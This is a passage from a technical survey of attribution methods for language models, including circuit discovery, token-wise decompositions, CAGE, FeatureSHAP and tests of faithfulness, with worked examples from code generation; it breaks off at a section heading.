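Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to score attention heads rather than prompt tokens. They wanted to find circuits, the small groups of components that carry out a particular task.

For each head, the relevant part is the difference between its activation on the current input and its average activation over a comparison dataset. CD-T carries this difference forward to the output and keeps the heads with the largest effects. Those heads become the new targets, and CD-T repeats the search in earlier layers. It also drops unnecessary heads from the circuit in each round. When the target is another head, CD-T measures the effect as the size of β divided by the size of γ, so the effect has no sign.

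One of the three test tasks was completing a Python docstring. A function has parameters such as `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring describes them in order. After a new `:param` marker, the model must name the next parameter. The model was a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. It answered correctly only 60% to 65% of the time, and Hsu and colleagues limited their analysis to the correct cases.

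The other two tasks used GPT-2 small and English sentences. Earlier researchers had found circuits for all three tasks by hand. Hsu and colleagues measured how well CD-T ranked the heads in those circuits above the rest, using ROC AUC, where 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is chance. CD-T averaged 97%. It took seconds, while an older automated method, ACDC, often took hours. Edge Attribution Patching, a gradient-based method, took about as long as CD-T but ranked the heads slightly less well on the two English tasks.

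CD-T's circuit for docstrings has nine distinct heads. Five are among the eight in the handmade circuit, and three more are in a larger version that the earlier researchers built by adding heads that helped. With only the nine heads working normally, the model still gave the right answer in 57% of the cases it had originally got right. The figure was 54% for the handmade circuit and 66% for the larger version. A circuit can therefore have a high AUC without reproducing everything the model does.

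Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations, which is true in the sense that β and γ always add up to the original activation. But when β and γ have opposite signs, the software may set one to zero and give the whole sum to the other to keep the numbers stable.

### Decompositions that score every token at once

Several related methods split each activation into one part per token instead of one relevant part and one irrelevant part, so a single pass scores the whole prompt. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) keep these parts separate from layer to layer, then convert them into contributions to the prediction. They report more faithful scores than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on several datasets.

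In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) built a version for autoregressive models, with one part for each token and another for the biases. To score a token, they subtract its part from the logits and measure how far the log-probability of the next token falls. They can add these scores over several output tokens, which gradient norms don't allow.

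DePass (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way but divides all of a neuron's output among the tokens. AttnLRP (2024) works backwards, starting with the logit and passing credit down through the layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares it with LRP and ALTI-Logit.

All five methods in this table treat normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, as multiplication by a fixed number. They differ in the other two operations:

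| Method | Attention weights | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler | fixed at their real values | replaces each activation function with its tangent line at the real input |
| DePass | fixed | divides each neuron's output among tokens with a softmax |
| LRP | fixed | passes credit through each neuron to its inputs, in proportion to what they supplied |
| AttnLRP | give half the credit to the values and half to the weights, then trace the weights' half to queries and keys | as in LRP |
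| ALTI-Logit | fixed | reports the layer's output as a separate contribution and traces it no further |

The choice for attention matters even in the two-word example, where the output was 4.52:

| Rule | "descending" | "order" | Not assigned to either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| Fixed weights | 4.40 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 2.41 | 0.27 | 1.84 |

Holding the attention weights fixed gives each word a score equal to its weight times its value. These scores add up to the total, but they give "order" no credit for the query that made the head attend to "descending". AttnLRP credits the query and the keys, but its softmax rule doesn't preserve the total, and 1.84 points are lost in this example. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias, since softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero.

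DePass's rule for feed-forward layers is also a convention. Suppose one token contributes 3 to a neuron, another contributes 1, and the neuron outputs 4. A proportional split would assign them 3 and 1, but DePass's softmax assigns them 3.52 and 0.48. The softmax also assigns a positive share of the activation to a token whose contribution is negative.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic and support it with a test. On factual prompts to a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, masking the top 10% of tokens as ranked with the softmax rule cut the probability of the correct answer by 80.8%, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% for two linear alternatives. DePass also beat gradient-based and attention-based methods when the test masked the top tokens, but it had no clear advantage when the test kept only those tokens. The token-level experiments did not include AttnLRP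 or DecompX.

DePass can also treat a word as one unit from the start. In one example, "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27 separately, while "Catalonia" scored 6.38 as a single unit, so the choice of units affects the scores here too.

Oh and Schuler used their scores to find which earlier words a small model, OPT-125M, relies on. Measures of how often two words occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom", best predicted a high score. Grammatical links were the next best predictors, and references to the same person or thing added little. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms.

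Arras and colleagues compared methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two logits and checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 82.3% | 74.7% |
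| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 57.9% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 32.1% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP differs from LRP in that it traces credit through the attention weights, which seems to help on Llama and hurt on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods' ranking changes between model families. A method that does well on one family may therefore do poorly on another.

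The test also assumes that the subject should get the most credit. Grammatically, the verb should agree with its subject, but Jumelet and colleagues' LSTM often defaulted to singular verbs. A method that described such a model accurately could rank the subject low and score badly.

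## Explaining a whole generated program

A developer who asks why a model wrote a program the way it did usually wants an explanation of a whole function of several hundred tokens, not one token. There are two ways to get a single number from a whole program (see the section on LIME). Rescoring adds up the log-probabilities of the original program's tokens under each changed prompt, as the sorting example has done so far. Regeneration has the model write a new program for each changed prompt and measures how similar it is to the original.

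Regeneration works with any model, but the analyst has to choose a similarity measure. It is also slower than rescoring, because the model has to generate each new program token by token but can score an existing program in one pass.

Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and we remove one unit at a time from the sorting instruction. The new lines below are invented. Token overlap is twice the number of code elements that two lines share, divided by their combined length. The code passes the test if it turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[3, 2, 1]`.

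| Unit removed | Fall in log-probability | Line the model now writes | Fall in token overlap | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "sort the list" | 8 | `return items[::-1]` | 0.76 | fails |
| B, "in descending order" | 4 | `return sorted(items)` | 0.29 | fails |
| C, "return a copy" | 1 | the same line as before | 0 | passes |

Removing C cuts the line's probability from 0.37 to 0.14, but the model still writes that line in this case, so only rescoring reveals the effect. Regeneration does not reveal a change in probability until another token becomes more probable than the original one. The new token then becomes part of the input for everything after it, so one early switch can lead to a completely different program.

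### When are two programs alike?

Take an invented request in three sentences: "Add up the prices above 100. Include prices of exactly 100. Use a single expression." The model writes:

```
def add_large(prices):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p >= 100)
```

Without the third sentence, it writes a loop that always returns the same result:

```
def add_large(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
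        if p >= 100:
            total += p
    return total
```

Without the second sentence, it writes the original function with `>` in place of `>=`. That deletes a single character and adds a bug.

CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs, averages four scores. Two count matching runs of up to four tokens, and one of these gives extra weight to keywords such as `for`. The third counts matching parts of the syntax tree, and the fourth compares how values pass between variables. The bug leaves the shape of the tree and the flow of values unchanged, so it lowers only the first two scores.

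| Similarity to the original | Equivalent loop | Version with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| CodeBLEU | below 0.71 | about 0.93 |
| Tests that include a price of exactly 100 | passes | fails |

Used as value functions, these measures lead to opposite attributions. Removing "Use a single expression" lowers CodeBLEU by at least 0.29, while removing "Include prices of exactly 100" lowers it by only 0.07. With the tests, the first sentence has an attribution of 0 and the second has an attribution of 1. CodeBLEU suits a developer who wants to know what influenced the code's form, but it could badly mislead one looking for the source of a bug.

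Pass/fail tests cannot distinguish an original program that fails from a changed program that also fails, however different the two are. *SalaMAnder* (2025), a Shapley method for mathematical reasoning, addresses the coarseness of right-or-wrong scores by combining correctness with the model's confidence. For code, an analyst can run both programs on the same inputs and calculate the fraction of results that agree, even when both programs are wrong. The inputs still need to be chosen carefully, since random prices would rarely include exactly 100.

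### A few tokens can dominate the sum

Rescoring avoids the choice of a similarity measure, but a log-probability has no lower limit, so a few surprising tokens can outweigh the rest of the program. Suppose a prompt asks for prices of "at least 100" and also for a comment naming the Oslo team, and the model writes a 200-token function. Removing one request at a time has these effects on the tokens concerned:

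| Request removed | Token | Probability before and after | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at least" | `>=` | 0.9 to 0.3 | 1.1 |
| the comment | `#` | 0.8 to 0.02 | 3.7 |
| the comment | ` Oslo` | 0.95 to 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| the comment | ` team` | 0.9 to 0.3 | 1.1 |

If the other tokens stay the same, the comment request scores 14 points and "at least" scores 1.1, even though the comment has no effect when the program runs. Unusual variable names cause the same problem. Small effects can also add up. If removing a code sample lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, the sample scores 10 points, even if the model would still have chosen the same tokens.

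Dividing the sum by the program's length doesn't help, because it divides every unit's score by the same number, 200. The analyst can instead leave comments out of the sum while keeping them in the input, or report a separate score for each line.

Repeated removal also takes a lot of compute for long programs. DeltaTrace, the method by Liang and colleagues described earlier, needs only two forward runs, one with the real prompt and one with the masked prompt, and one backward pass. The backward pass is like the one that computes gradients, except that it uses secant slopes: the change in each operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the earlier saturation example, a secant between the two ends gives the phrase its full 5.01 points. When two changed quantities are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them, so the sorting formula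 again gives 7, 3 and 1.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became unlikely. DeltaTrace did best on ten tasks and FlashTrace, an earlier method, on the other three. None of the tasks involved writing code. The closest was following a variable through a chain of assignments. On the longest chain, DeltaTrace only slightly beat FlashTrace (0.140 against 0.143, lower is better).

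### CAGE: passing credit back through generated tokens

A sum over the whole program doesn't explain one late line, which may depend on the prompt mainly through earlier code, as the last `total` did in the earlier example. Walker and Ewetz introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) in December 2025, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, to follow such chains. It works with any method that can explain a single token:

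1. For each generated token, score every earlier token, in both the prompt and the generated text.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each token's list of scores by its sum, so that the list adds up to one.
3. Multiply the shares along each path from the output back to the prompt, and add up the paths that end at the same prompt token.

Take a prompt with two tokens, p1 and p2, and an output with two tokens, y1 and y2. After step 2, the shares are:

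| Token explained | From p1 | From p2 | From y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 60% | 40% | |
| y2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Half of y2's credit goes directly to p2, and the other half goes to y1. Of the credit that goes to y1, 60% traces back to p1 and 40% to p2. So p1's share of y2's credit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and p2's share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, discards the credit that went to y1, so p1 gets none.

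If A is the table of shares, with a row and a column for every token, the traced shares are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and each successive power of A covers paths one step longer. The paper also gives a formula for a single token that, taken literally, stops at A² and so misses chains through two or more generated tokens. CAGE explains a longer output by adding up the rows of Y for the tokens in that output.

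Step 2 gives zero to any phrase that worked against the output, so CAGE can't show opposition. It also gives every generated token exactly one unit of credit to pass on, so a closing bracket that was certain anyway counts as much as the operator that decides what the program does. Summed log-probabilities have the opposite problem, because a few tokens dominate the sum. CAGE must also assign a full unit of credit for a token that the model would write whatever the prompt.

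Walker and Ewetz normalise scores because raw scores can grow out of control or keep changing sign as they pass along the graph. They tested this on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B. For a method that removes sentences, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both parts of the normalisation, 0.212 with only the negative scores removed and 0.214 with raw scores. For a method that combines attention with Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354. They write that relaxing either constraint "consistently degrades performance", but the second method did slightly better with only the negative scores removed than with the full normalisation.

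The main experiments used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, and mostly scored sentences instead of tokens. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 deletion tests, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. The larger average improvement of 40% comes from a different test, which used maths word problems padded with the filler "Unrelated sentence." and counted how many of the relevant sentences got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The biggest gains came with methods that remove or replace sentences, while the score for Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. This measure rewards spreading credit evenly, which suits a word problem that needs every sentence. None of the experiments used code, and in many programs one requirement matters far more than the others.

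*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea, summing direct and indirect paths, to models that read both images and text. It also scores the intermediate tokens, so a reader can see which generated words carried the most credit.

### FeatureSHAP: a method built for programs

Unlike CAGE, which needs scores for every generated token, FeatureSHAP needs only the model's text. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues designed it specifically for software engineering. The 2026 journal version of *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* describes three components, each of which a user can replace.

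The splitter divides the prompt into units. For written requests, GPT-4.1-mini does this by following three examples and must return exact pieces of the original text that together reproduce it. For source code, a parser separates the function's header from its top-level statements. The modifier deletes units, and the comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original, using CodeBLEU for programs and BERTScore for written summaries of code. FeatureSHAP then turns the similarities into scores that add up to one.

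Because a language model does the splitting, the units can change between runs. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each of the 1,140 prompts in BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. On average, 86% of the runs for a prompt produced its most common split. At least half of the prompts got the same split every time, but for the least consistent, the most common split appeared in only two of the ten runs. Judged against one researcher's manual split of 400 prompts, the splitter made about half as many errors as cutting at full stops. Some units have little content of their own, such as "Note that: ", which is a separate unit in one of the examples given to the splitter.

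To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant unit into each prompt and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. The inserted unit should then score zero. It was either a nonsensical sentence, for instance about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, or a requirement from another prompt. Here are the average scores of the inserted unit for two of the four models on code generation, where lower is better:

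| Model and inserted unit | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Language-model judge | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, nonsense | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | not tested | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, other requirement | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, nonsense | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | not tested | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, other requirement | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

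FeatureSHAP beat TokenSHAP and random scores for every model, on both code generation and summarization, but the experiment's design almost guarantees this. FeatureSHAP ran with a sampling ratio of zero, so it used only what the paper calls the essential combinations of units. In TokenSHAP, on which FeatureSHAP builds, these are the prompts that lack exactly one unit, and FeatureSHAP's average of seven evaluations per prompt is consistent with this. One of these prompts lacks only the inserted unit, so it is identical to the original prompt. Vitale and colleagues had already selected cases where the model gives the same output with and without the inserted unit. Removing that unit therefore has no effect, and leave-one-out has to rank it last or joint last. TokenSHAP has no such guarantee because it removes one word of the inserted sentence at a time and leaves the rest in place.

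The selection also limits the results to the prompts where the model was least sensitive to additions. For GPT-4.1-nano, only 127 of the 1,140 prompts remained when the addition was a nonsense sentence, and 54 when it was a requirement from another prompt. The test doesn't check whether FeatureSHAP ranks the real requirements correctly. The judge, GPT-5-mini, did about as well as FeatureSHAP on GPT-4.1-nano by reading only the prompt and the output, so a method can give irrelevant text a low score without measuring the model.

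With so few evaluations, the scores are also closer to leave-one-out scores than to Shapley values, and they share leave-one-out's weakness with repeated requirements. Deleting the unit that describes the task may leave a prompt that only specifies an output format. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts can make the model behave in ways that don't reflect normal use.

For code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, each FeatureSHAP explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, while each TokenSHAP explanation took 51 seconds and cost $0.015. Across models, TokenSHAP needed about 142 evaluations per prompt because it removes tokens instead of larger units. A developer could run FeatureSHAP after each change to a prompt.

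A low score for a requirement may mean that the model ignored it, or that the code would have met it even if the prompt had left it out. The developer has to read or test the code to find out which.

Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network, about half of them PhD students and seven from industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, though one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. Participants rated faithfulness by judging whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output, so their answers measure plausibility, as in the MExGen survey. The study did not compare the explanations with random highlighting or no highlighting. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

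### When the model writes a different program each time

FeatureSHAP's tests chose the most likely token at every step. Coding assistants often sample tokens randomly instead, so a score based on regenerating the program reflects both the effect of removing a phrase and random variation. Caching one answer per prompt, as llmSHAP does, doesn't remove that variation from the score.

The sampling method by Rauba and colleagues separates the effect of changing a prompt from the ordinary variation between answers. It compares answers to the original prompt with one another, then with answers to the changed prompt. Suppose programs from the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another and 0.78 to programs generated after a certain phrase is removed from the prompt. Someone who compared just one program from each prompt would estimate the phrase's effect at about 0.22, but 0.20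 of that is ordinary variation.

Their statistical test then gives each token a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. In a medical example, none of the five words with the largest effects was statistically significant, though a ranking alone would have made them look important. They also found that the correlation between the rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few samples and stabilized as they drew more.

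An analyst who tests each token in a long prompt has to correct for the number of tests. With 200 tokens and a 5% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance even if none mattered. Rauba and colleagues also compare answers by embedding similarity, which could miss small bugs, as CodeBLEU does.

Test results for code are more useful when the analyst samples many programs and compares pass rates than when the analyst checks whether one program passes. If 18 of 20 programs pass with a phrase in the prompt and 11 of 20 pass without it, the phrase probably matters. Smaller effects take more samples to detect. Reliably telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 200 programs for each version of the prompt.

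### Repositories and coding agents

Much real code depends on other files. In repository-level completion, a search tool adds passages from those files to the prompt, and some passages help only in combination, such as an interface and its implementation. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng et al., 2026) applies Shapley values to up to ten such passages. Its value function is the average log-probability per token of the correct completion, taken from the repository. The scores therefore show which passages would help the model write the correct code, but they don't explain why it wrote the code it did.

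Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, too many to run through the model. Huo and colleagues measure only Δ, each passage's effect on its own, and estimate the value of a combination S with a formula:

v(S) = σ(β × sum of Δ over the passages in S) − ½

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so extra passages add less and less, and β sets how quickly their contribution shrinks. The method then computes exact Shapley values for the formula.

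This step can't find passages that work only together, because a passage with no effect on its own has a Δ of zero and so gets a Shapley value of zero. The formula also always increases with the sum, so a passage with a larger Δ adds more to any set of the others, and the Shapley values rank the passages in the same order as their separate effects. Any benefit from real interactions has to come from the next step. In that step, the model writes completions for a limited number of combinations, including pairs and triples of the passages with the largest Δ, and the method keeps the best. Huo and colleagues train a model to imitate these choices and report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

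That last step combines rescoring with regeneration. It first picks candidates by log-probability, which takes little compute, and then generates new completions to check which ones help. Huo and colleagues also tried exact match and edit similarity as value functions, but log-probability gave the best final results.

Coding agents complicate attribution further because they choose what to read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared agents with and without a file of instructions about the repository. Agents with the file ran more tests, explored more and used more of the repository's own tools. Rescoring only the final patch with the transcript fixed does not capture this influence, because the files the agent opened stay the same. Measuring it requires running the agent again without the instructions.

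Such runs take a lot of compute, so researchers usually compare a few whole contexts instead of scoring every unit. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 different contexts for 70 multi-file repair tasks and runs each repository's tests on the results. Before each run, it checks that the context contains every line that the correct patch deletes. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the agent couldn't see the code it had to change.

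Other methods work from the transcript of a finished run. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back through a conversation the way CAGE traces a token. It finds the three most relevant earlier turns, then repeats the process for each of them, stopping when it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the call that requested it. In one conversation, an airline agent promised a full refund from travel insurance. A single attribution pass pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance. Tracing further back led to the user's statement that the reason for cancelling was ill health.

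Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. The method can also run an open model on a closed model's transcript, as it did with GPT-4.1 conversations. The scores then show where the transcript contained the information, not necessarily what GPT-4.1 relied on. The conversations came from customer service and similar tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long coding sessions.

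*ContextBench* (2026) takes a simpler approach and requires the agent to list the files and lines it used before it submits a patch. The list is easy to check against the repository, but it is still the model's own account of what it did.

Some questions about an agent's patch can be answered without a language model's scores. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) replays the agent's edits and records which step last changed each part of the patch. It then removes one part at a time from the finished patch and checks whether the result is still acceptable. If it is, that part was probably unnecessary, although weak tests can make necessary code look superfluous. The edit history shows with certainty which step wrote a line, so attribution only has to explain what led the agent to take that step.

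## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Plausibility measures how well attribution scores match what people expect, and faithfulness measures how well they match what drives the model's output. Scores can be plausible without being faithful. In the earlier example where a model wrote ` >` in place of ` >=`, most programmers would expect "at least" to explain the choice of operator, but the sample comment pushed the model towards ` >`. A method that always highlighted what a person would pick would be little use for debugging, because it would show what should have influenced the output, even when something else did.

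In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both properties on seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The table shows their results for film reviews. The first column measures agreement with the human markings, where 1 is perfect. The second shows the average fall in the predicted probability after removing between 1% and 50% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring.

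| Method | Agreement with people | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The first three methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Attention weights agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME caused the largest fall on six.

### Deletion and insertion

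The deletion test checks whether the units with the highest scores really matter most:

1. Rank the eligible units from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the first unit, keep the output fixed and record the target score.
3. Remove the next unit as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the recorded scores, join them with straight lines and compute the average height of the curve, which researchers usually report as the area under it.
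5. Repeat the test with random orders.

In the sorting example, deleting A, then B, then C lowers the log-probability from −1 to −9, −11 and −12. Deleting them in reverse order gives −2, −6 and −12. Both curves start and end at the same points, but the first drops sooner. A lower curve means a better ranking. The first curve's average height is −8.83, compared with −4.83 for the second, so the area between them is 4.

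A random order shows how far the score would fall if the ranking contained no information. The average over all six orders is −6.94, so A, B, C, at −8.83, beats chance by 1.89 points. This comparison is needed because removing almost anything from a prompt makes the original output less likely. A useless ranking would also beat a random one about half the time, so the size of the margin matters as well as the number of wins.

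The insertion test starts with no units and adds them back, highest score first. Adding them in the order A, B, C gives −12, −6, −2 and −1, so the curve's average height is −4.83. A higher curve is better in this test.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. Leave-one-out gives the three units scores of 8, 4 and 1, Shapley values give 7, 3 and 1, and contextual decomposition gives 6, 2 and 1. All three methods rank the units in the same order, so they get identical results. The analyst should rank by signed value, not absolute value. A phrase with a large negative score made the output less likely, so removing it early would raise the curve and penalise a correct score.

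### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for a selected set of units. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output's score when the analyst removes the selected units, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only those units, and lower is better. Their scores are probabilities, but log-probabilities work the same way. If we select A and B in the sorting example, comprehensiveness is −1 + 11 = 10 and sufficiency is −1 + 2 = 1.

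A selection scores well on comprehensiveness if it leaves no useful evidence behind, and on sufficiency if it can support the output alone. The two measures can give conflicting results when a prompt contains the same information twice. In the earlier example, where a docstring and a comment both specify that prices are in cents, selecting only the docstring gives perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero, the same as for an irrelevant unit. Some papers reverse the direction of these measures. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, for instance, high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

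Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for any random change to the input. When the change consists of removing a set of units R, the formula is

infidelity = average over R of [ (sum of the scores in R) − (real fall when R is removed) ]²

Zero means that the scores predict every removal exactly. The result depends on which sets the analyst removes:

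| Sets removed | Leave-one-out (8, 4, 1) | Shapley values (7, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| each unit alone | 0 | 0.67 |
| all three together | 4 | 0 |
| all seven combinations, equally weighted | 1.14 | 0.57 |

Yeh and colleagues proved in general that each method scores best on the removals it was designed for. Leave-one-out has the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes one unit at a time, and Shapley values do when it removes random combinations with KernelSHAP's weights. The gradient does when the test makes tiny changes to one input. A paper that introduces a removal-based method and tests it with similar removals therefore gives its own method an advantage, as Sequential Integrated Gradients does in its film-review tests.

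Yeh and colleagues also measure stability as the largest change in the scores that a small change to the input can cause. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every prompt the same scores would be perfectly stable.

### Unfamiliar inputs and mismatched questions

In a removal test, the output can become less likely because the deletion removed information the model was using or because it left damaged text. If deleting a bracket makes the output less likely, a method that ranked the bracket high scores well in either case. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy from image classification, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained on data with these gaps, but the result may not apply to the original model.

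Madsen and colleagues include this concern in their definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training included such changes. By this standard, a test that leaves gaps in the prompt cannot establish faithfulness for an ordinary autoregressive model, though a test that edits one normal prompt into another could still qualify.

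*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a language model may ignore the supplied text and answer from memory, which would make removal tests unreliable. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found signs of this in biographies, where removing the selected sentences had a limited measured effect for every method. The problem is partly the choice of measure. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, low scores for the passage are correct, but comprehensiveness doesn't reward them because it rewards only large drops after removal. Infidelity does reward an attribution that correctly predicts no change.

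A test can also measure something other than what the attribution scores explain. Nguyen's rule for preventing this is to change only the eligible features, keep everything else fixed and measure the same score that the attribution method explained. For a whole program, that means rescoring the original program instead of generating a new one.

Tests that use the same prompt and score can still differ in how they allow the network to respond to a removal. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) runs its tests in two versions, with attention weights either recomputed after each removal or kept at their original values. A method that holds attention weights fixed, such as DePass, measures what the second version tests, so it could do badly on the first without having made an error.

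### Fluent replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed a test for autoregressive models in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. It replaces important words with others that fit, so the text stays fluent. They first train a second language model, the editor, on sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. The editor sees the masked sentence and its label, such as "positive", and learns to restore the original. The test then has four steps:

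1. The model under study labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up.
2. The analyst masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the runner-up label.
4. If the model's label does not change, the analyst masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A more faithful method should change the model's prediction with fewer masked tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh flagged an input as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When they chose tokens by gradient norm, they flagged 20% of inputs to the chat version of Gemma-2b after deleting the tokens, 95% after replacing them with a mask token, and only 1% to 8% after editing them. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, they flagged almost no inputs with any technique. The objection that masking creates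 unfamiliar inputs therefore applies more to some models than to others, and a general coding assistant is more like the chat version.

These are the average percentages of tokens masked for film-review sentences with one of the three editors, where lower is better and 50 is the maximum:

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 |
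| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 |

On the chat model, every method performs close to random, and on a set of news articles, none consistently beats random. But the low rank of Integrated Gradients is weak evidence against it, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along the path, and earlier results suggest that even 50 can be too few. For Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, but not for the gradient methods, they also scaled the scores for the two labels to the same length before subtracting them, which can distort the comparison.

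The editor can flip a label by replacing a neutral word with "terrible", even if the neutral word had no effect on the model's original prediction, so a flip doesn't show that the original word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification. Editing a program would be much harder, because the editor would have to keep the code valid and aim for a specific alternative program.

The probabilistic score by Shilpika and colleagues needs no editor because it averages over the model's own likely replacements. A faithfulness test could use the same average as its removal step, but this would take a lot of computation.

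### Removing the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and Pramanik and colleagues used the same measures for HETA. Soft sufficiency treats each token's score as the probability of keeping that token. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of the samples and has it set to zero in the rest. Soft comprehensiveness treats the score as the probability of removing the token. Both then measure how much the next-token distribution changes.

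Huang and Chan found that this design is flawed because a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps or removes more text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores beat Integrated Gradients on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, because the model received more of the review.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average reaches a set target. For example, scores of 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.25. Raised to the power 0.46, they become 0.66 and 0.35, which average about 0.5. The order of the scores stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

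With this correction, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods ranked the top words badly or the model needed more context to do the task. ReAGent's average comprehensiveness was about the same as that of random scores on both 7–8-billion-parameter models, although Huang and Chan ran it with fewer steps to save time. The comparison did not include HETA, whose sixfold lead over ReAGent came from the uncorrected measure and may partly reflect the amount of text removed.

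Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did best on corrected comprehensiveness, and no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Their test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so it does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

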